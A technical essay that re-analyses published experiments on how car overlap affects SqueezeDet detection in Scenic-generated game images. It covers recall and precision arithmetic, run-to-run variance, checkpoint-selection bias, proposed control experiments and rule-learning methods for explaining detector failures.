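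| Cars in the test set | 800 | 800 |
| Recall | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| Cars found | about 766 | about 657 |
| Cars missed | about 34 | about 143 |

SqueezeDet therefore missed about 109 more cars in the overlap set, or roughly one more in every four images.

We can use precision to estimate how many of the 143 missed cars the detector found but outlined badly, since each bad box also counts as a false positive. If it finds the front car and outlines the rear car badly, precision for that image is 50%. Precision averaged 94.6% across the 400 overlap images. The average loss of 5.4 points adds up to 2,160 points, enough for only 43 images that each lose 50. So at most about 43 of the missed cars had a badly placed box of their own, and for the other 100 or so the detector's final output had no separate box.

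The limit of 43 is approximate because the precision and recall used may come from different versions of a network. The team saved five versions of each network late in training and used the highest precision and the highest recall among them. Even so, badly drawn boxes and conflicting label conventions probably explain only a minority of the misses.

Recall doesn't show which of the two cars the detector missed. In their 2018 preprint, Fremont and colleagues wrote that the network "has difficulty detecting the partially-occluded car", which is the natural reading, but they gave no separate count for front and rear cars. If SqueezeDet missed front cars at the ordinary rate of 4.3%, it missed about 17 of the 400 front cars and 126 (31%) of the 400 rear cars. If it found every front car, it missed 36% of the rear ones. But the total would be the same if it missed 18% of each, and then hidden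 pixels could not be the whole explanation, because nothing in the program hides the front car.

### What still differs between the two sets

Both test sets in the comparison contain two-car images from the same game, captured and labelled in the same way, with the same default mix of car colours, weather and times of day. The same trained networks process both sets.

The largest remaining difference is probably distance, because only the overlap program always puts one car behind the other. If roads filled the whole field of view, cars in the two-car set would average 20 metres away. In the overlap set, the front car would average about 17 metres and the rear car about 24. A car at 24 metres looks about a sixth narrower and shorter than one at 20, so SqueezeDet could miss more of the rear cars simply because they look smaller.

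Distance and occlusion also go together in photographs. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) studied pedestrians in KITTI's street images. Their detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded ones and 27% of the largely occluded ones. But the occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres, compared with 13.2 for the visible ones), so distance may explain some of the difference in misses.

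KITTI's standard difficulty levels for cars have the same problem. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues describe "easy" cars as fully visible and at least 40 pixels high, and "moderate" cars as partly occluded, sometimes only 25 pixels high, and allowed to extend further outside the picture. When the team trained a detector other than SqueezeDet on 200,000 Matrix images, it scored 68.0 on easy cars and 52.6 on moderate ones. We can't say how much of that difference comes from occlusion, because moderate cars can also be smaller.

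A rough calculation suggests that distance explains only a small part of the gap for the Scenic images. If roads filled the field of view, about 36% of the cars in the two-car set, or 288, would be more than 24 metres away. SqueezeDet missed only 34 cars in the whole set. Even if all 34 were beyond 24 metres, the miss rate at that range would be 12%, compared with about 31% for rear cars at all distances in the overlap set.

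Real roads are narrower than the field of view, so fewer cars may be beyond 24 metres. On a narrow, straight road, distances would be spread more evenly and about 160 cars would be that far away. The same extreme assumption then gives a miss rate of 21%, which is still too low. The 31% figure depends on the assumption about front cars, but distance could account for most of the extra misses only if it mattered far more in the overlap set than in the two-car set.

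Scenic places every car at a known position, so anyone with the original scenes could replace this estimate with a direct measurement. They could sort the cars in both test sets into distance bands and compare recall within each band. Onyenweaku and colleagues used bands of 5–10 metres, 10–20 metres and over 20 metres to check that their score for recognising occluded pedestrians wasn't just measuring distance.

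Scenic's rejection rules also slightly change the mix of roads and car models. This could raise or lower recall, but it seems unlikely to quadruple the number of misses.

SqueezeDet was also trained on few images of heavily overlapping cars, because its training set came from the two-car program, where heavy overlap is rare. The finding that overlap led to more misses is therefore limited to detectors with this kind of training. One way to test how much this scarcity matters is to add overlap images to the training set, which recovers part of the lost recall.

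### A control with the second car in full view

A better control would keep both cars at the same distances and move the second one sideways until the first no longer hides any of it. In the overlap program, this takes a change to one line:

```
leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (5, 6.5)
```

For two cars of average size whose centres are 15 and 22 metres from the camera, the boxes separate at a sideways distance of about 3.3 metres. For two of the largest cars, they separate at about 4.7 metres. The new range is beyond both distances, although pairs very close to the camera could still overlap and would have to be removed. The sideways move puts a car that was 22 metres away less than a metre farther from the camera.

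If the two programs are run separately, however, their images would also differ in road width. A car 5 metres to the side often lands off the road, and Scenic then rejects the scene, so the control images would come mostly from wide roads. To avoid this, the researcher could move only the second car in each overlap scene, render the scene again, and keep only the pairs in which both positions are valid. This would restrict the test to wide roads, but equally for both versions.

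The researcher should also copy the second car's heading from the original scene. Otherwise, if the car ends up on the other side of the road, Scenic will turn it around to match the road map, and the image will show its front instead of its back.

The two images in each pair would then have the same camera position, front car, weather and time of day, and the same model, colour and heading for the second car. Only the second car's sideways position and the background behind it would change. The researcher can count how often the detector finds the second car in one image but not the other.

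Suppose that in 110 of 400 pairs, the detector finds the rear car only when it is in full view, and in 10 pairs only when it is partly hidden. In the other 280 pairs, it finds the car both times or misses it both times. Overlap then causes a net loss of 100 detections out of 400, which lowers recall for the rear car by 25 percentage points. If the counts were instead 30 and 10, recall would fall by only 5 points, and most of the 31% miss rate would need another explanation, such as distance.

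Another option is to remove the front car and leave the second one in place. This keeps the second car's distance and most of its background the same, and it works on narrow roads. But only one car remains in the image, so the comparison must use the second car's own detection rate rather than recall for the whole image. Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered scenes in CARLA twice, with and without the objects in front, to measure how much of each pedestrian was visible. They divided the number of pedestrian pixels visible in the full scene by the number visible with nothing in the way. A researcher could measure cars the same way and plot the miss rate against the share of the car that is hidden.

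*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a similar approach for stop signs, in which one variable at a time was changed from a base scene in CARLA. Objects such as an ambulance hid the sign to a low, moderate or high degree. Graded occlusion gives a stronger test than a single comparison because, if overlap causes the misses, the miss rate should generally rise as more of the object is hidden.

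### Checking a claim about overlap

For any claim that overlap makes a detector miss objects, it is worth checking four things:

- **Number of objects:** The overlapping and ordinary images should contain the same number of objects, preferably at the same distances.
- **Labels:** The labels for training and for both test sets should come from the same source and follow the same rule for hidden parts.
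- **Metrics:** The study should report both precision and recall, since a fall in precision alone does not mean that the detector missed more objects.
- **Front and rear:** The study should count misses separately for the object in front and the one behind it.

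## Repeating the result over training runs and new samples

Repeating the two-car comparison will give slightly different figures from 95.7% and 82.1%, because chance affects the result in three ways. Running the Scenic programs again produces new test images. A new random choice of training images gives the detector different examples to learn from. Training twice on the same images also produces different networks, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the images.

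Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet eight times for each row of their 2019 results. The differences between the eight runs depend on the row:

| Training set | Training images in each run | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | apparently the same 5,000 | apparently the same |
| Matrix with 5% overlap | the same 250 overlap images, replacing a new random choice of 250 Matrix images | apparently the same |
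| 1,000 two-car | the same 1,000 | apparently the same |
| Two-car with 10–30% overlap | a new random choice from 1,000 images of each kind | apparently the same |

The study therefore accounts for randomness in training and, for the mixtures, in the choice of training images. It does not seem to account for variation in the test scenes, since the team describes only one test set per scenario in each experiment.

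### Adding overlap images to the two-car training set

The mixtures test whether some of the misses occur because heavy overlap is scarce in the two-car training set. If so, replacing some two-car images with overlap images should raise recall on the overlap set. The team kept the total at 1,000 images, so a gain could not come from having more data.

| Overlap images in training | Recall, two-car set | Recall, overlap set | Cars missed in overlap set (of 800) |
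|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | about 143 |
| 10% | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 | about 105 |
| 20% | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | about 82 |
| 30% | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 | about 79 |

The first 100 overlap images prevented about 38 misses, the next 100 about 22, and the last 100 only about three. Recall on ordinary two-car images did not fall, and precision on the overlap set rose slightly from 94.6% to 96.0%.

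These results are good evidence that the makeup of the training set causes many of the misses. When overlap images make up 30% of the training set, the recall gap between the two test sets shrinks by a little more than half, from 13.6 points to 6.4. The remaining gap could come from the hidden pixels or from training on only 1,000 images.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of the overlap images helps. It might be that they contain more distant cars, rather than the overlap itself. A researcher could check this by adding training images from the control program described earlier, which moves the second car sideways into full view. If 200 of those images raised recall on the overlap set as much as 200 overlap images did, the distant cars would explain the improvement.

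### Adding overlap images to the Matrix training set

In the main experiment, the team replaced 250 of the 5,000 Matrix images, or 5%, with overlap images. SqueezeDet trains on batches of 20 images, so each batch contained one overlap image on average.

| | Matrix images only | With 5% overlap images |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap set: precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlap set: recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
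| Overlap set: AP | 61.7 ± 2.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
| Matrix set: precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Matrix set: recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Matrix set: AP | 36.1 ± 1.1 | 36.0 ± 1.0 |

The main gain is in precision. The overlap test set contains 400 cars, so the rise in recall means the detector found only about six more of them, 269 instead of 263.

We can also estimate the number of false boxes. In his thesis, Fremont describes scoring the predicted boxes in order of decreasing confidence. A box is correct if it matches a car that no earlier box has matched, and false otherwise, so a second box on the same car counts as false. He then adds up the correct and false boxes over the whole test set. By this method, a precision of 62.8% with 263 cars found means about 156 false boxes, and 68.9% with 269 found means about 122.

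Training on the overlap images thus removed about 34 false boxes but added only six detections. Most of the 34 were probably surplus boxes. If most had been badly drawn boxes around cars that the detector otherwise missed, correcting them would have raised the number of cars found by about as much. This fits the wording of Fremont's thesis, which attributes the low precision to "spurious" boxes, whereas the paper calls them "lower-quality".

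This experiment gives weaker evidence than the two-car mixtures that overlap itself causes the gain. The 250 overlap images are the only Scenic images in the training set, and the test set comes from the same program. The overlap images could help simply by showing the detector what Scenic images look like and how their labels treat the hidden parts of cars. Replacing 250 Matrix images with ordinary two-car images instead would show how much of the gain comes from this.

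### Comparing the gains with the variation between runs

Fremont and colleagues do not define ± with their tables. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs differ. Or it could be the standard error, which describes how far the average of eight runs is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √8, so it is about 2.8 times smaller.

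The choice matters most for precision in the Matrix experiment. The gain is 68.9 − 62.8 = 6.1 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the gain is

√((6.1² + 3.2²)/8) ≈ 2.4 points

and the gain is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If the ± figures are already standard errors, we leave out the division by 8. The standard error of the gain is then 6.9 points, and the gain is only 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

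| Comparison | Difference | In standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation | In standard errors, if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on two-car set vs overlap set, no overlap images in training | 13.6 | 26 | 9 |
| Overlap recall, two-car training with 20% overlap images vs none | 7.6 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Overlap recall, two-car training with 10% overlap images vs none | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
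| Overlap AP, Matrix training with 5% overlap images vs none | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Overlap precision, same comparison | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Overlap recall, same comparison | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation is the more likely interpretation. Otherwise, precision on the overlap set would have a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs of the same Matrix training, which seems too large for networks trained on the same images.

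The two-car recall gap is large on either reading. The calculation treats the two recall figures as independent, although the same eight networks produced both. But even if the errors in the two averages always had opposite signs, the gap would still be about seven standard errors on the less favourable reading.

In the Matrix experiment, by contrast, there is no good evidence that recall improved. If the true gain is 1.6 points and the ± figures are standard deviations, it would take about 77 runs per row for the gain to equal three standard errors. Twelve runs per row would be enough for the precision gain.

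### Uncertainty from the choice of images

The ± figures do not account for the choice of test images. If the 400 overlap images happened to be unusually difficult, all eight networks would score too low, and averaging their results would not correct the error.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the number of cars. If a detector finds each of 800 cars independently with probability p, the standard error of its recall is √(p(1 − p)/800). This is 1.4 points for the overlap set, 0.7 for the two-car set, and about 1.5 for the gap in recall between them. The observed gap is 13.6 points, about nine times its standard error. Cars in the same image are not independent, since darkness or rain can hide both. But even if the detector always found both cars or missed both, the standard error of the gap would be only 2.2 points. New test images from the same programs are therefore very unlikely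 to eliminate the gap.

The two-car baseline also depends on a single set of 1,000 training images. By the earlier estimate, about one in seven contains overlapping cars, and the number would typically vary by about 11 from one set to another. In the mixtures, the first 100 overlap images raised recall by 4.8 points. If the effect is proportional, 11 more or fewer would change recall on the overlap set by about half a point. The overlap in ordinary two-car images is usually milder, so the real effect is probably smaller.

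### Reporting the best saved network

A detector's scores fluctuate from step to step during training. To reduce the effect of this, the team saved several versions of the network near the end of each run and reported the best results. In the 2019 Matrix experiment, they saved ten versions, ten steps apart, and picked the one with the highest sum of precision and recall. In the two-car experiment, they saved five versions, 250 steps apart, and took the highest precision and the highest recall among them.

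The best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a network's true recall stays at 80%, while the measured recall of each saved version varies around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measurements vary independently, the best of five averages about 82.3%, the best of ten 83.1%, and the best of 50 84.5%. Versions only ten steps apart are nearly the same network, so the real bias is smaller.

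Researchers usually avoid this bias by choosing the version using its scores on a separate set of validation images, or by deciding in advance to use the last one. The team's description suggests that they chose the version using its scores on the test images.

This bias probably makes the recall gap between the two-car set and the overlap set look slightly too small, because picking the best score inflates recall more when scores vary more. Recall varies more between runs on the overlap set (±1.4) than on the two-car set (±0.5). If it also varies more between saved versions, picking the best version raises the overlap set's 82.1% by more than the two-car set's 95.7%.

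### Why the 2018 gains were larger

In the September 2018 version of the paper, Fremont and colleagues reported much larger gains from adding overlap images to the Matrix training set:

| | 2018: without → with overlap images | Change | 2019: without → with overlap images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap precision | 62.6 → 78.8 | +16.2 | 62.8 → 68.9 | +6.1 |
| Overlap recall | 76.0 → 78.8 | +2.8 | 65.7 → 67.3 | +1.6 |
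| Matrix precision | 66.2 → 72.2 | +6.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 | +0.2 |
| Matrix recall | 60.9 → 62.0 | +1.1 | 37.1 → 37.0 | −0.1 |

In 2018, the team wrote that performance on the original Matrix data "actually becomes significantly better". In 2019, they called it unchanged.

The team made at least two changes between the versions. In 2018, they averaged the mixture over eight runs, but the baseline appears to be a single run. One run can easily be several points too high or too low, and any error in the baseline changes the calculated gain by the same amount. In 2019, they averaged both over eight runs.

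They also changed the rule for choosing a saved version of the network. In 2018, they saved 50 versions per run and took the best precision and the best recall separately. Suppose one version has a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, and another has 60% and 75%. Under the 2018 rule, they would report 80% and 75%, a combination that neither version achieved. Under the 2019 rule, they would choose the second version and report 60% and 75%.

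These two changes could explain why the gain in overlap precision shrank. The mixture's score fell by about 10 points between the versions, perhaps because the new rule is stricter. That rule should also have lowered the baseline's score, which stayed almost the same. This could happen if the single run in 2018 scored about 10 points below average. With a standard deviation of 6.1 points, such a run would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

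A third change, in how recall was calculated, may explain the large drop in Matrix recall. Both versions of the paper describe precision and recall as averages over images, but Fremont's thesis, which gives the same Matrix figures as the 2019 paper, calculates them from total counts over the whole test set. The two methods can give very different results when some images contain many cars. If a detector finds both cars in one image and 3 of 12 in another, its average recall is 62.5%, but it has found only 5 of 14 cars, or 36%.

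The lone-car experiment somewhat supports this explanation. Each of its test images contains one car, so adding up the counts would not change recall. It would lower precision, because images with many false boxes would get more weight. In all nine variations of the scene, precision is 8 to 16 points lower in the thesis than in the 2018 paper, while recall differs by less than one point.

None of these changes affects the main evidence about overlap. The two-car figures are identical in the 2018 and 2019 appendices, and every row in the 2018 appendix was already an average of eight runs. Recall is the same under both methods of calculation.

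### Repeating the experiment with new scenes

The team's later publications report the same runs of the Matrix experiment as the 2019 paper, not new ones. Fremont's thesis, the October 2020 preprint of the journal article by Fremont and colleagues, and the published article all contain the same figures as that paper, down to the ± values.

A useful repetition by an independent group would vary all three sources of chance:

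1. Generate a new set of 1,000 two-car training images for each of eight runs, and train one network on each set.
2. Generate five new test sets of 400 images from each of the two programs. Write down the rule for removing bad images before looking at any detections.
3. Use the last saved version of each network, and test all eight networks on all ten test sets.
4. Publish the number of cars found and the number of false boxes for every network and test set, along with the confidence threshold.

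This would give 40 recall figures for each program. They would show how much recall varies between the eight networks because of training, including the choice of training images, and how much it varies between the five test sets because of new scenes. If recall is again about 82%, chance should make it vary by roughly 1.4 points from one overlap test set to another. Much larger differences would suggest that something else had changed between the sets, such as how strictly the images were filtered.

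## From one failing image or scenario to the conditions that matter

SqueezeDet's 82.1% recall on the overlap set is an average over scenes it handles well and scenes in which it misses a car. To find out what makes some scenes harder, a researcher can take one failing image and vary its features by hand. Fremont and colleagues did this for a failure that did not involve overlap. A researcher can also generate many images from one scenario and use an algorithm to search for rules that separate the failures from the successes. Kim and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which one car hides another.

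### One car detected as three

Fremont and colleagues trained a SqueezeDet network on 4,000 Scenic images, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. In one test image, the network detected three cars where there was only one, which gives a precision of 33.3%.

The team wrote a Scenic program that reproduces the scene exactly. The scene shows a Dominator, one of the game's car models, from behind at noon in very sunny weather. The car is 10.4 metres from the camera and points about 27 degrees away from the line of sight, as calculated from the program's coordinates.

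They then wrote nine variants of this program, each of which kept some features of the scene and let Scenic choose others at random. To vary the background, for example, they moved the camera and the car together to other places on the map. To vary the car's position and angle slightly, they used the `mutate` statement, which adds random noise to both and, in this case, to the colour as well. They generated 150 images from each variant and tested the same network on them.

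Changing a feature that contributes to the failure should remove the extra boxes from many images and so raise precision, while changing an irrelevant feature should leave precision low.

| Round | What the variant changed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour | 80.3% |
| 1 | Background | 50.5% |
| 1 | Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% |
| 2 | Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
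| 2 | Position, anywhere in view, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| 2 | Position and angle, without restriction | 67.5% |
| 2 | Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| 3 | Position, staying close, with the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| 3 | Position, staying close, and model | 58.6% |

Recall was at least 98.6% in every variant, so the network almost always found the car and the failures were extra boxes. If every failing image again had three boxes, a precision of 50.5% would mean that about 74% of the images failed. A precision of 62.8% would mean about 56% failed, and 80.3% would mean about 30%.

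After the first round, the car's model and colour seemed to matter most and the background least. The later rounds tested which aspect of the car's position mattered. With the apparent angle fixed, precision was 58.9% for cars at any distance and 52.4% for close cars, which the team took as confirmation that closeness contributes to the failure.

That difference of 6.5 points is weak evidence on its own. If failing images have three boxes, the difference between two variants has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so this one is less than two standard errors. The evidence is stronger from the variants that seem to let the angle vary too, where precision was 67.5% for cars at any distance and 53.1% for close ones, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Fixing the angle barely changed precision for close cars (52.4% compared with 53.1%).

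The effect of the model and colour depends on where the car is. At the original spot, changing the model and colour raised precision from 33.3% to 80.3%. When the background varied too, precision was only 61.3%, about 11 points higher than when only the background varied. The original spot therefore seems to have been an easy place to detect most other cars. Background was "least important" for this Dominator, but it made a 19-point difference for cars in general at the same distance and angle.

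These interactions are a reason not to rank features by changing each one once. The team seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because they let the car model vary in the broader scenario they wrote for retraining. Replacing 400 of the 4,000 training images with images of close cars raised precision on ordinary test images from 82.9% to 87.4%, while replacing them with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image lowered it to 78.7%.

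### The same steps for one overlap image

To apply the method to overlap, a researcher would pick an image in which SqueezeDet finds the front car but misses the rear one, and write a program that reproduces it. In the 2019 version of Scenic, the program could look like this, where X, Y and H stand for the camera's recorded position and heading:

```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'CLEAR'
ego = EgoCar at X @ Y, facing H deg
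paint = CarColor.byteToReal([120, 120, 125])
c = Car offset by 1 @ 14, facing 5 deg relative to ego,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'], with color paint
d = Car beyond c by 1.5 @ 7, facing 5 deg relative to ego,
    with model CarModel.models['BLISTA'], with color paint
```

The front car `c` is 14 metres ahead of the camera and 1 metre to the right. The rear car `d` is 7 metres beyond it and 1.5 metres to the side of the line of sight. Each variant needs only a small edit:

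| Edit | What varies |
|---|---|
| Delete `at X @ Y, facing H deg` | The background |
| Delete the first two lines | The time and weather |
| Delete the model and colour of `d` | The rear car's appearance and size |
| Delete the model and colour of `c` | The front car's appearance and size |
| Replace `14` with `(8, 20)` | The distance of both cars |
| Replace `1.5` with `5` | The rear car moves into full view |

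The right measure is the share of images in which the detector finds the rear car. This share starts at zero because the researcher picked an image in which the detector missed that car. Precision would be a poor measure because a missed car with no box of its own does not lower it.

Suppose the detector finds the rear car in 25% of the images with new backgrounds, 30% of those with a new rear car, and 90% of those with the rear car in full view. The overlap would then be the main reason for this miss. If the detector instead found the rear car in 85% of the images with new backgrounds, the miss would have more to do with the original location on the map.

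Two of the edits can also change how much of the rear car is hidden. A different front car may be wider and hide more of it, and moving both cars closer to the camera also hides more. The researcher should therefore record the fraction of the rear car that is hidden in each image and compare images in which that fraction is similar.

Some misses are borderline, and almost any change to the scene will make them disappear, so the variants should be compared with each other rather than with the original image. One image is also a small sample of the roughly 143 misses in the overlap set. Repeating the exercise for 20 of them, chosen at random, would show whether the same feature matters each time. With four variants per miss and 30 images per variant instead of 150, this would take 2,400 scenes.

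### Learning rules from a T-junction scenario

Varying features by hand works only for features the researcher thinks to try. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019), Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues instead used algorithms to search for conditions under which SqueezeDet fails. They presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Their detector was trained on 10,000 Grand Theft Auto V images, each with one to four cars.

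One of their four scenarios is a T-junction on an elevated road, where one car blocks the view of another. The camera has a fixed position, and the time is between 6:00 and 18:00. The program places the first car somewhere in view, then the second 2 to 3 metres to the side and 1 to 3 metres closer or farther along the line of sight. Both cars are between 5 and 30 metres from the camera.

Before Scenic applies its other requirements, the second car is as likely to start in front of the first as behind it, unlike in the overlap program. The printed program also omits `deg` after the range of headings, so Scenic would treat the numbers as radians and the cars could face nearly any direction.

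The team followed these steps:

1. Generate 950 images to learn from and another 950 to test the rules on.
2. Run SqueezeDet on every image and label the result correct or incorrect.
3. Attach the label to the features of the scene, such as the weather, the time, and each car's model, colour, heading and distance from the camera.
4. Use an algorithm to extract rules that predict the label from these features.
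5. Add the best rule for failure to the Scenic program, generate 500 new images, and count how many are incorrect.

The last step guards against rules that fit the first images only by chance.

### Which images count as incorrect

Kim and colleagues labelled an image correct if its F1 score was above 0.8. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

An image with two cars counts as incorrect if the detector misses one. If it finds the other and draws no false boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

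| Result for an image of two cars | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars found | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | correct |
| Both found, plus one false box | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | incorrect |
| One found, the other missed | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | incorrect |
| One found, the other badly outlined | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | incorrect |

A false box also makes a two-car image incorrect, because it lowers F1 to exactly 0.8, which is not above the threshold. The image is therefore correct only if the detector finds both cars and reports nothing else. The threshold is more lenient with four cars, where one miss gives an F1 of 0.86.

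SqueezeDet failed on 27.7% of the original T-junction images. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17.9% of cars missed in the overlap set, because it is a percentage of images rather than cars and includes false boxes. The roughly 143 misses in the overlap set would mean errors in 18% to 36% of its 400 images, depending on how often the detector missed both cars in an image.

### Decision trees and anchors

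A decision tree splits the images by one feature at a time. Suppose 263 of the 950 images are incorrect. The algorithm might find that 150 of the 350 images with a close first car are incorrect (43%), compared with 113 of the other 600 (19%). It would then search each group for another useful split. The splits from the top of the tree to a final group form a rule, such as "the first car is close and it is raining".

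Anchors start from a single prediction instead. An anchor is a set of conditions that holds for the given scene and is usually enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the other features are. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, one example is the condition that a person's education is at most high school. The precision of an anchor r for a scene x is

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r)

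where f is the model that makes the prediction and z is a random scene. (This is a property of the rule, unlike the precision of a detector's boxes.) The coverage of an anchor measures how large a part of the possible inputs satisfies it. "The weather is rainy" has more coverage than "the weather is rainy and the first car is red". As *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output, the method returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen level of precision.

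Estimating an anchor's precision takes many predictions, and rendering a new image for each would be slow. So Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from a scene's features whether SqueezeDet would succeed. They then looked for anchors for the forest's predictions. These anchors may not hold for SqueezeDet where the forest's predictions are wrong, which is another reason to test them on new images.

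The team also tried both methods with information from inside SqueezeDet. They looked for patterns of active and inactive neurons in one layer that often occurred with incorrect results. They then split the incorrect images by whether they showed a given pattern, to give the rule-finding algorithm a more uniform group of failures. A person cannot tell what is in an image from the neuron pattern alone. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later explored using models trained on both images and text to describe a vision network's internal representations in words.

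### The rules for failure and success

All four methods found rules that made failures more common in the 500 new images:

| Program for the T-junction | Incorrect images |
|---|---|
| Original | 27.7% |
| With rule from anchors | 35.7% |
| With rule from a decision tree | 41.8% |
| With rule from anchors and neuron patterns | 42.2% |
| With rule from a decision tree and neuron patterns | 44.9% |

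The increase from 27.7% to 44.9% is about 6.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the best three methods are too small to tell which is best.

The best rule for failure shares two of its conditions with the best rule for success:

| Feature | Rule for failure | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7:30 or later | 7:30 or later |
| Weather | any type except "neutral" | any type except "neutral" |
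| Distance of the first car | less than 11.3 m | at least 11.3 m |
| Model of the first car | any | one of eight models |

Time and weather conditions are the same in both groups, so they cannot explain the difference between them. These conditions probably come from earlier splits in the decision tree. The distance of the first car distinguishes the rule for failure. The rule for success also restricts the car's model, so the two groups are not exact opposites. Under the rule for success, the share of correct images in the held-out test set rose from 72.3% to 82.3%.

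The "first" car is the one the program creates first, so a first car within 11.3 metres may be either the one in front or the one partly hidden. The second car's centre is never more than about 4.2 metres from the first car's, so the rule mostly selects scenes in which both cars are close to the camera.

SqueezeDet handled 55.1% of the images correctly even under the rule for failure, so satisfying the rule makes failure more likely but not certain. The rule can apply to at most about 62% of the original scenes, because otherwise the failures it accounts for would exceed the 27.7% observed in total. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 95.6% of the original "feature space", but that figure cannot be the share of scenes that satisfy it.

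### Failures caused by pedestrians

The T-junction was the only scenario in which plain anchors did worse than plain decision trees at producing failures. Kim and colleagues suspected that the cause was the pedestrians the game adds automatically. Some appeared close to the camera, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. One such false detection makes an image count as incorrect even if SqueezeDet finds both real cars.

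The game provides no data about pedestrians, so no rule could include them. If they appear equally often in all scenes, they add failures everywhere and make the real conditions harder to find. But if the game puts more people on the streets at certain hours, a rule about the time of day could actually reflect the effect of pedestrians.

Rendering the same scene several times would show how often the label depends on something Scenic does not control, such as pedestrians. Suppose a researcher renders 100 scenes five times each and the label changes between renderings in 15 of them. Scenic's features are identical each time, so they cannot explain those changes. The researcher could also check each false box by hand and leave out images in which it surrounds a person.

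*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes decision rules, learned from test results and checked against domain knowledge, that can sometimes help with this sort of cleaning by identifying spurious failures. The rules work only if the recorded inputs contain some trace of the problem, and the pedestrians in Grand Theft Auto V do not reliably leave one. Kim and colleagues suggested moving to a simulator with deterministic control, such as CARLA.

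### Why a condition is not yet a cause

A rule can be based on the wrong feature. In another of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, a single car crosses a traffic island, and the best rule for success is that the car's x coordinate on the game map is at least −198.1. SqueezeDet doesn't receive map coordinates, but the camera stands at x = −209.1, so the rule here amounts to the car being more than 11 metres away. If the researcher moved the whole scene a kilometre east, the coordinate rule would stop working, but a rule about distance might still hold.

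Distance could itself stand in for something else at the T-junction. When both cars are closer to the camera, several things change together:

- The front car may hide more of the rear one.
- The cars look larger, and more of them may lie outside the picture.
- With the camera fixed, the cars occupy a different part of the junction and have a different background.

The rule is compatible with any of these explanations, and also with a failure that has nothing to do with overlap. The lone car that Fremont and colleagues' network reported as three was 10.4 metres away. In the traffic-island scenario, which also has only one car, the best rule for failure requires the car to be within 8.84 metres and of one model, the Pranger. Similarly trained detectors thus failed on close cars even when no other car was present. Some of the T-junction failures could be extra boxes around a close car rather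 than misses of a hidden one, and the F1 label doesn't distinguish the two.

Separating the failures by type before extracting rules would help. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) builds on the same researchers' earlier method for grouping failing images that appear to share a root cause. It describes the conditions behind failures as logical expressions over simulator settings, such as the angle of a driver's head. For the T-junction, even just separating images with a missed car from those with a false box would be useful.

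Features that Scenic draws independently are easier to interpret. If the program chooses the weather independently of the cars' positions, a difference in failure rates between rain and sunshine is good evidence that the weather has an effect, though it may act through the pedestrians. Distance is harder to interpret because it depends on the car's position, which also determines what is behind the car and how much the car hides. Scenic's rejection rules can also link features, such as a car's size and the places where it fits.

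To test for a cause, the researcher has to change the feature and see whether the result changes. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) discusses this approach for simulations of machines controlled by software, where the question is which changes to a failing input would restore correct behaviour. For the T-junction, the researcher could take 200 failing scenes with a first car closer than 11.3 metres and render three altered versions of each:

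1. Move both cars 8 metres farther away, adjusting the sideways distance so that about the same share of the rear car stays hidden.
2. Move the rear car sideways into full view, as in the control described earlier.
3. Remove the rear car and leave everything else unchanged.

If SqueezeDet detects the missed cars mainly in the second version, occlusion is the more likely cause. If it detects them mainly in the first, closeness matters more. False boxes that remain around the front car in the third version do not depend on overlap. The researcher should also render the original scenes again without changes, because some failures will disappear once the pedestrians are gone.

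## Why the detector may miss the second car

The published figures are compatible with several explanations for the missed cars, and more than one may be right. Each makes a different prediction:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few overlapping cars in training | Recall rises when overlap images join the training set |
| Too little of the rear car visible | Misses increase with the hidden share of the car, and some remain after any amount of training |
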